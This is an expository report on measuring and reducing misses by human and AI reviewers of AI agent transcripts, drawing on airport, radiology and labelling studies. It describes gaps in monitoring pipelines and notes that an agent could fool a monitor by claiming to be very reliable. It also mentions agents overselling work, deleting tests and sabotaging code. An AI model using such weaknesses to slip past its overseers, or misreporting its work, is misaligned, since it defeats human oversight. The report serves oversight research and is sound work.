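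Expectations about prevalence can matter even without experience of it. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues divided 22 radiologists into three groups that read the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, each group read the images twice with different expectations. One group, for example, expected 9 abnormal images the first time and 15 the second. Accuracy, measured by AUC, did not change significantly. But an unchanged AUC does not rule out a change in the threshold for calling an image abnormal, and the lowest stated prevalence was 30%, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseers who expect misbehavior in one case in a thousand.

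### What to expect from people who read transcripts

People who oversee AI are probably more like the participants who received feedback than those who did not, but they get feedback mostly on the transcripts they flag. Someone usually investigates a flagged transcript and may report that nothing was wrong, while nobody checks the transcripts a reviewer approves. At 2% prevalence, about 92% of Overseer A's flags would be false, so the reviewer would repeatedly hear about false alarms but almost never about misses. This gives the reviewer a reason to flag less, even if they were already missing too much.

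The low-prevalence effect is therefore the more likely danger where reviewers learn the outcome of their flags. This is an inference, because the laboratory experiments usually gave feedback on every verdict. Feedback on flags alone could have a stronger effect, because it never corrects a miss, or a weaker one, because it is late and infrequent.

Concept change is more plausible when reviewers get no feedback and the definition of misbehavior is vague. In the public coding sessions that Transluce studied, most overselling was mild. A reviewer who stops seeing severe cases could start calling mild ones severe. If a developer then released a more honest model, the flag rate might stay the same because the reviewer's standard had changed. Having reviewers judge some old transcripts again would reveal this shift. The shift is less likely when the question is definite, such as whether the agent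 deleted a test.

Both effects could also occur in the same person. Someone might start flagging minor exaggerations while reading each transcript less carefully, which would increase false alarms on mild cases and misses on well-hidden ones. A single criterion for the whole test set would average these changes and could show no shift. Investigators should therefore report results separately for mild and severe cases.

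No published experiment appears to have measured how prevalence affects people's detection of misaligned behavior in AI transcripts. Levari's participants shifted their standard for judging written proposals, but the proposals were short, and participants did not have to search them for a hidden problem. A transcript may run to hundreds of steps, and the evidence may be an omission, such as a test the agent never ran. Reviewers also see far fewer transcripts in a day than experiment participants see pictures in an hour, so they may learn more slowly how rare misbehavior is.

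The main obstacle to testing for this effect with transcripts is the time it takes to read them. At 1% prevalence, a person would have to read 2,000 transcripts to see 20 misaligned ones, which takes about 167 hours at five minutes each. Ten people would need nearly 1,700 hours. A test at 5% would take a fifth as long and would still be in the range where most picture experiments found a large shift. It could establish whether the effect exists for transcripts at all, though it would not show what happens at 0.1%.

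### AI reviewers told different error rates

Seeing thousands of acceptable cases cannot make an AI monitor less likely to flag transcripts if it judges each one in a fresh session, but information in its instructions about how common misbehavior is can still affect its judgments. If a developer raises the monitor's threshold for flagging each time staff complain about false alarms, the whole system can also become less likely to flag transcripts, even though the model has not changed.

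Lijo tested how stated error rates affect Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model reviewed short financial briefs, each containing nine figures for three companies, and could look up the correct figures one at a time. Some briefs contained one planted error. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and an error that reached the client as ten hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average compared with checking nothing when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error.

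When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more figures as the rate rose. But in 96% of reviews, the reviewer checked either every figure or none. At a stated rate of 2%, about three-quarters of reviews included no checks. At 5%, a little over half covered every figure, and at 10% and above, all of them did.

The reviewer then judged 40 briefs, 12 of which contained an error, under different instructions:

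| Instructions | Errors caught | Briefs sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate (30%) | 12 of 12 | 0% |
| False error rate (3%) | 3 of 12 | 22.5% |
| False error rate (3%), with a warning that it was unverified | 5 of 12 | 17.5% |

The false 3% figure reduced the hit rate from 100% to 25%. The reviewer corrected the brief whenever it looked up a figure that exposed the error, so all the misses came from reviews in which it never checked the relevant figure. This is consistent with the reviewer stopping its search sooner, and there was no sign that it demanded more evidence before making a correction. The warning had little effect. In 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

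Under the stated costs, checking nothing cost less at 3%, so the reviewer decided sensibly based on false information. An agent that reports its own track record could exploit this by claiming to be very reliable. The result comes from one model that was given unusually explicit costs, and the intervals around these rates are wide. Lijo also notes that the part of the experiment with truthful rates had almost no errors at the lowest rates, so it cannot show whether the model has anything like the human low-prevalence effect.

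*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied the evidence threshold instead. Six open-weight base models, and versions of them further trained to act as assistants, judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% shifted the threshold toward answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both rates, so the threshold could not move. The models' ability to tell AI texts from human ones changed much less and in no consistent direction.

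Laubrock also compared the shift with that of an ideal judge who accepts the stated share as true. Such a judge would multiply the odds that any text is AI-written by 16, because the prior odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1. The base models multiplied them by only 1.2 to 4. Five of the six post-trained models shifted too far, multiplying the odds by about 39 to 56,000, while the sixth multiplied them by only about 3.

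Word order also mattered, and for one post-trained model, naming the human share first reduced the multiplier from about 42,000 to about 270. These figures are calculated as if the models' answer probabilities were literal beliefs, but post-trained models tend to give more extreme probabilities in general. Most of the models were also poor at recognizing AI texts, so they had little evidence of their own to weigh against the stated share.

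A monitor told that misbehavior is very rare could therefore become far more reluctant to flag than the true prevalence justifies, even if the stated rate is correct. Judging authorship differs from judging misalignment, though, and neither experiment used the strongest models available. A developer can test for this effect much more easily in a monitor than in people, by running the monitor on the same transcripts with several stated rates and comparing its hits and false alarms. If the results differ, the developer should not report the hit rate from one version of the instructions for another.

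## Testing overseers during real work and reducing their misses

A hit rate measured on a test set may not hold in real work, where reviewers rarely find anything. A company can check by planting cases with known answers among the transcripts its reviewers read every day. Airports have long tested their staff this way.

### Planted weapons at airports

Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. A security officer, or screener, who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the software put it there. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when, according to Schwaninger and Wales, the psychologist Donald Broadbent said people often suggested it for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

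In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. After catching one, the screener had to examine the same bag again without it, because the bag could still contain a real weapon. When a screener flagged a bag with no planted threat, staff inspected the bag further.

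The study measured how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' hit rates that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which Buser and colleagues consider enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score leads to consequences such as compulsory retraining.

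The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how a test's reliability grows with its length. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability *kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes 3.86 times as many images, or about 359, close to the 357 found in the airport's data. By the last half-year, even a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images, because average hit rates had risen so high that screeners differed little.

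The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in 1,184 tests. A TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. TIP scores are therefore related to real detection, but they were higher than the covert-test scores. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who catches 90% of planted images to catch 90% of real threats.

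Some X-ray images with software-added threats are easy to spot because they look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images. About 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat added to loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with it added to a bag.

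The evidence that TIP improves detection is mostly indirect. TIP makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback, and both could keep them readier to flag. But a target rate of 2.9% is still low enough that laboratory experiments find many extra misses. Neither of these airport studies compared screeners with and without TIP. The hit rate in Buser's data rose over the four years, which could mean that screeners improved or that they had come to recognize the stored images. The airport also had no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Without one, a higher hit rate could reflect either better discrimination or a lower threshold for flagging.

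### Planting transcripts in a review queue

A company that plants transcripts should include every kind of misbehavior it worries about, from blatant to subtle. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats that represent what screeners have to find. The airport in Buser's study used libraries of about 1,000 images and replaced at least a tenth every year. Transcripts probably need replacing much sooner, because a reviewer who spent an hour on one may remember it and tell colleagues. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest items first when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

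To hide a planted case, testers can start from a real transcript by the same agent on the same kind of project and change only the steps they need. For example, they could remove a test run and leave the agent's claim that the tests passed. An agent that announces its plan to sabotage the company would be too obvious to make a useful test. Before using the cases, testers can mix them with ordinary transcripts and ask colleagues outside the review team to pick out the altered ones by signs of editing, not by the misbehavior. If the colleagues do better than chance, the altered transcripts are distinguishable from real ones.

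Planted cases also have to be rare. If a tenth of the queue is planted, the test measures how reviewers behave when misbehavior is common. When Evans and colleagues hid mammograms showing cancer in clinical work, they raised the cancer rate only to about 1%. At that rate, 50 planted cases require a queue of 5,000 transcripts, or about 420 hours of reading at five minutes each. Ten reviewers could share the work in about a week, but each would see only about five planted cases, so the test would measure the team's detection rate but not each reviewer's.

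If the team caught 35 of the 50 planted cases, its hit rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. With 200 cases and the same hit rate, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. Fifty cases are also too few to judge one person fairly, because a reviewer whose true hit rate is 80% would catch 35 or fewer about 6% of the time.

A planted case must not set off a real response. The review software can keep a hidden list of planted cases and, when a reviewer tries to escalate one, show that it was planted before anyone suspends an agent or calls a security team. The software must also intercept approvals, so that if a reviewer misses a planted backdoor and approves the code change, the code isn't merged. After a reviewer catches a planted problem in an otherwise real transcript, someone should read the original version, just as baggage screeners look at the bag again.

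Companies should tell reviewers that tests occur, but not when. The screeners in Buser's study knew about TIP, and discovering secret tests could destroy reviewers' trust. However, people may try harder when they suspect a test. A reviewer may also dismiss a real case as a probable test, so companies should require reviewers to report suspected tests in the same way as real cases.

Transcripts have an advantage over bags because someone normally investigates each flag on an ordinary transcript. The company can therefore count false alarms as well as hits, and calculate *d′* and *c*. To do this, it needs to collect all the results in one place. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that airports had not sent complete TIP results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The missing data limited the use of the results in training.

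### What AI companies disclose about their reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic use "offline" monitoring for their internal agents, meaning that monitors and people review transcripts only after the agents have acted. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts testers have written to contain harmful actions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from an AI policy research institute, concludes that outsiders cannot tell from the published results how well the whole process works.

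Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript, and Anthropic does not report how often the attacks reach a person. OpenAI found that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported, but GovAI considers this weak evidence. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. AI models filter and summarize the flags, and people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or 1 in 2,000. The filters presumably favor the most serious cases, but Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.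 Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to find out what two of the companies' monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of the people who read the flags.

GovAI recommends that companies publish two results for synthetic attacks: the share that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Suppose a company plants 200 attacks. Its monitor flags 160, the filters pass 120 of these to people, and the reviewers escalate 84. The monitor's hit rate is 80%, but the company catches only 42% of the attacks. GovAI's two figures would be 60% and 70%, which multiply to 42%. The company can also use them to see where it might improve, since 80 attacks never reached a person and reviewers dismissed another 36.

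GovAI also wants companies to report the share of their models' output they monitor in each type of deployment. If the attacks in the example came only from monitored work, and the company monitored 90% of its agents' activity, it would catch about 38% of attacks overall. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity, monitored or not, and reporting the share that nobody catches.

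GovAI also recommends reporting the delay between an attack and its detection. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reading three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to also measure the time until someone fixes the problem. A hit rate that counts this incident as a success doesn't measure the damage an agent could do before it is stopped.

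GovAI's last recommendation is that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise these figures mean little. Reviewers might escalate 70% of attacks in which an agent openly deletes data, but very few in which it chooses a slightly unsuitable dataset. A company that wants to look safe also has a reason to choose attacks that are easy to catch. Nobody has a collection of well-hidden sabotage by deployed models to compare the synthetic attacks with, so how closely they resemble real ones is partly a matter of judgment.

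A company could run the equivalent of an airport's covert test by having a team use a real agent, in a contained copy of the company's systems, to try to get sabotage past every stage of review. If reviewers caught far fewer of these attempts than of the synthetic transcripts, that would mean the transcripts were too easy. Publishing separate results for easy and hard attacks, with an example of each, would let outsiders judge the difficulty for themselves.

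Testing Anthropic's reviewers with planted cases would be slow. At 50 readings a week, it would take about two years to accumulate 50 planted cases at a planting rate of 1%, or about eight months at the airport's 2.9%. However, if the filters work well, misbehavior may already be fairly common among the 50 transcripts read each week, and testers could then plant more cases without changing what reviewers expect.

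### Changing the feedback that reviewers get

If reviewers miss too many planted cases, a company can try to make them more willing to flag cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested one way to do this on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous.

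The app revealed the right answer after participants judged a third of the images. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for some participants and 50% for others. Among the remaining images, 20% showed blasts for all participants. Some participants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability of a blast. The researchers randomly assigned the app's users to the four conditions, but users chose whether to enter a contest.

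When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and wrongly flagged about 10% to 15% of the normal cells. These rates were similar for both kinds of answer. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. A lower threshold for flagging cells produces this pattern, and there is no sign that people became better at telling the cells apart. Part of the effect may come from seeing more blasts overall, because the extra ones raised the share of blasts among all images from 20% to 30%.

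Epping and colleagues recommend two separate sets of known cases. One measures performance, and positives should be as rare in it as they are in real work. The other gives feedback and can contain as many positives as the company likes. Using one set for both would change reviewers' behavior while the company is trying to measure it.

### Recalibrating probabilities

Probability answers allow a further correction, because people's probabilities are often consistently too low or too high. Epping and colleagues recalibrated them with this formula, where *p* is the original probability and *f* the corrected one:

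ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] = *α* × ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *β*

The formula works on log odds, which are zero at 50%. Multiplying by an *α* above 1 widens the differences between log odds, and adding a positive *β* raises them all. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 2 and a group's average answer is 35%. The log odds are ln(0.35/0.65), or −0.62. Doubling this and adding 2 gives 0.76, or a probability of 68%. An average of 10% would become 8%. The 35% case would now count as a probable blast, while the 10% case would remain unlikely.

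The researchers estimated *α* and *β* separately for each person from the feedback images, where they knew the answers. They then averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image and recalibrated the averages. The table gives the results for the images without feedback when 20% of the feedback images showed blasts. An answer of 50% or more counts as a flag.

| Who judged each image | Misses | False alarms |
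|---|---|---|
| One person, either kind of answer | 35% to 40% | 10% to 15% |
| One person, recalibrated | 58% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no answers | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually | About 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated individually and as a group | About 9% | About 3% |

Recalibrating individuals made misses worse. Someone who judged 200 images got feedback on only about 67, of which about 13 showed blasts, too few for a stable correction. More fundamentally, when only one image in five shows a blast, a person with modest ability who gives accurate probabilities will seldom be more than 50% sure that an image shows one, so a 50% cutoff misses many blasts.

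The drop from 55% to 9% came entirely from a change of threshold, not from a gain in ability. Recalibrating the group's averages raises or lowers them without changing their order, so the AUC stays the same. With *α* and *β* both at 2, for instance, a cutoff of 50% after recalibration flags the same images as a cutoff of 27% before it. The group did discriminate better than individuals, but that was because averaging nine answers cancels out some of their errors.

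Averaging probabilities can also work better than counting yes/no answers, because it takes into account how unsure each reviewer is. If four of nine reviewers put the chance of misalignment at 90% and the other five put it at 45%, only four would answer yes, but the average is 65%. In the experiment, when 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, groups that gave probabilities missed far fewer blasts than groups that answered yes or no, even before recalibration.

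A company that gives feedback on an enriched set also needs to correct for the higher rate of misalignment in that set. Suppose half of the feedback cases are misaligned but only 2% of real transcripts are. The formula's probabilities will be right for the feedback set but far too high for real work. Subtracting ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, from *β* corrects for the difference, if the cases are otherwise alike. The 68% in the example above would become about 4%. That may still be worth a flag, since the best cutoff is 2% if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

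Reviewers' misses can also spread to AI monitors. When Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition models on the nine-person yes/no labels, the models missed 24% of blasts, not much better than the labels' 28%. Models trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts when 20% of the feedback images showed blasts. A developer who trains a monitor on reviewers' verdicts should therefore correct the verdicts first.

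The experiment is good evidence that feedback and recalibration can move a threshold in paid work outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence of how much they would help with AI transcripts, because blasts made up 20% of the images, far more common than severe misbehavior usually is, and a cell image, unlike a long transcript, doesn't have hundreds of steps where a reviewer could overlook something.

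### How voting can add misses

Companies often ask several people to judge the same case and follow the majority. This can increase misses, as Epping and colleagues found when they reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which students classified the same kind of cell images. When 10% of the images showed blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majorities of three, five and seven missed progressively more. If each person has the same chance *m* of missing a case and errors are independent, a majority of three misses it with probability *m*³ + 3*m*²(1 − *m*). When *m* is above 50%, the majority misses more often than an individual does, and its miss rate rises as voters are added. For *m* = 0.511, a majority of three misses 51.6% of cases and a majority of seven misses 52.4%.

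The increase is small here because the example treats all cases as equally hard. Suppose instead that 40% of misaligned transcripts are blatant and 60% are subtle, and that each reviewer catches 90% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. One reviewer then misses 52% of all misaligned transcripts, while a majority vote of seven reviewers misses 58%. The vote catches nearly all the blatant cases but only 3% of the subtle ones, because the one or two reviewers who typically notice a subtle case are outvoted.

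A company can require fewer votes. The next table is for seven independent reviewers who each miss 51.1% of misaligned transcripts and are assumed to flag 12% of acceptable ones.

| Flag the transcript if | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone, flags it | 49% | 12% | 1.15 |
| At least 4 of 7 flag it | 48% | 0.5% | 2.49 |
| At least 3 of 7 flag it | 76% | 4% | 2.42 |
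| At least 2 of 7 flag it | 93% | 20% | 2.31 |
| Anyone flags it | 99% | 59% | 2.13 |

Having seven people judge each transcript about doubles *d′* if their mistakes are independent. The number of votes required to flag a transcript then works mainly as a threshold. Compared with a single reviewer, requiring a majority of four votes reduces false alarms but hardly increases hits, while requiring three votes improves both. Real reviewers make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, and there would be none if all their mistakes were identical.

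Seven readings per transcript are seldom practical, so double reading, in which two people judge each transcript, is more realistic. If either reader can flag it, the hit rate rises from 49% to 74% and the false-alarm rate from 12% to 23%. Most of this change comes from a lower threshold for flagging, since *d′* rises only from 1.15 to 1.39. In 10,000 transcripts with 10 misaligned ones, the second reader would find two or three more and add about 1,050 false alarms, or more than 400 for each extra hit. That many false alarms may be acceptable when checking for sabotage of safety research, but hardly when checking for exaggerated claims in routine work.

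Adding a third person to settle disagreements reduces the false alarms. But if this person has the same ability as the first two and only casts the deciding vote, the decision becomes a majority vote of three, and the miss rate goes back up to 51.6%. The third person needs something the first two lacked, such as time to rerun the agent's code, which can improve discrimination.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

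Letting people find targets often for a short time can also make them readier to flag. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Wolfe's group in which people searched for rare targets without feedback, but occasionally had a brief block where targets were common and every answer got feedback. People became readier to report a target, and this lasted into the next block of rare targets. They seem to have judged how common targets were from the brief blocks because only those gave feedback.

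A company could start each transcript reviewer's shift with ten archived cases, half of them misaligned, and reveal the correct answer after each. At five minutes per case, the session would take 50 minutes, about a tenth of an eight-hour day. The practice should change how readily reviewers flag transcripts but not how well they distinguish misaligned behavior from benign behavior, though those who seldom see real sabotage might also learn what it looks like. Nobody knows how long the effect would last for transcript reviewers. The company should exclude these cases from its measured hit rate because reviewers know that many of them are misaligned.

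Feedback that exaggerates misses also makes people readier to flag. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers told participants that some of their correct "nothing there" answers were misses. In another, with mammograms, exaggerated summaries of missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. A company that misled its reviewers like this would risk losing their trust. It could get the same effect honestly by showing reviewers the planted cases they actually missed.

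Caruso and colleagues report that forcing people to wait before they answer can also reduce the shift toward caution. A minimum reading time might improve discrimination if reviewers use it to read parts of a transcript they would have skipped, but it will only slow them down if they just wait for the button to appear.

### Rotation

Rotating screeners between positions addresses fatigue but not the rarity of threats. The screeners in Buser's study changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, cites a study in which checkpoint screeners detected fewer planted images after ten minutes when the workload was high. Since TIP records only hits, this drop could mean that tired screeners see less or that they require more evidence before reporting a threat. It is therefore unclear whether rotation preserves their ability to tell threats from harmless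 items or keeps them from becoming more reluctant to report.

A reviewer cannot hand over a 90-minute audit after 20 minutes without losing track of it, so transcript reviewers would have to switch tasks between cases. They could alternate between reading the queue and investigating flags that colleagues have raised. A company could test whether this helps by recording how long each reviewer had been working when a planted case appeared, and comparing hits and false alarms early and late in a shift.
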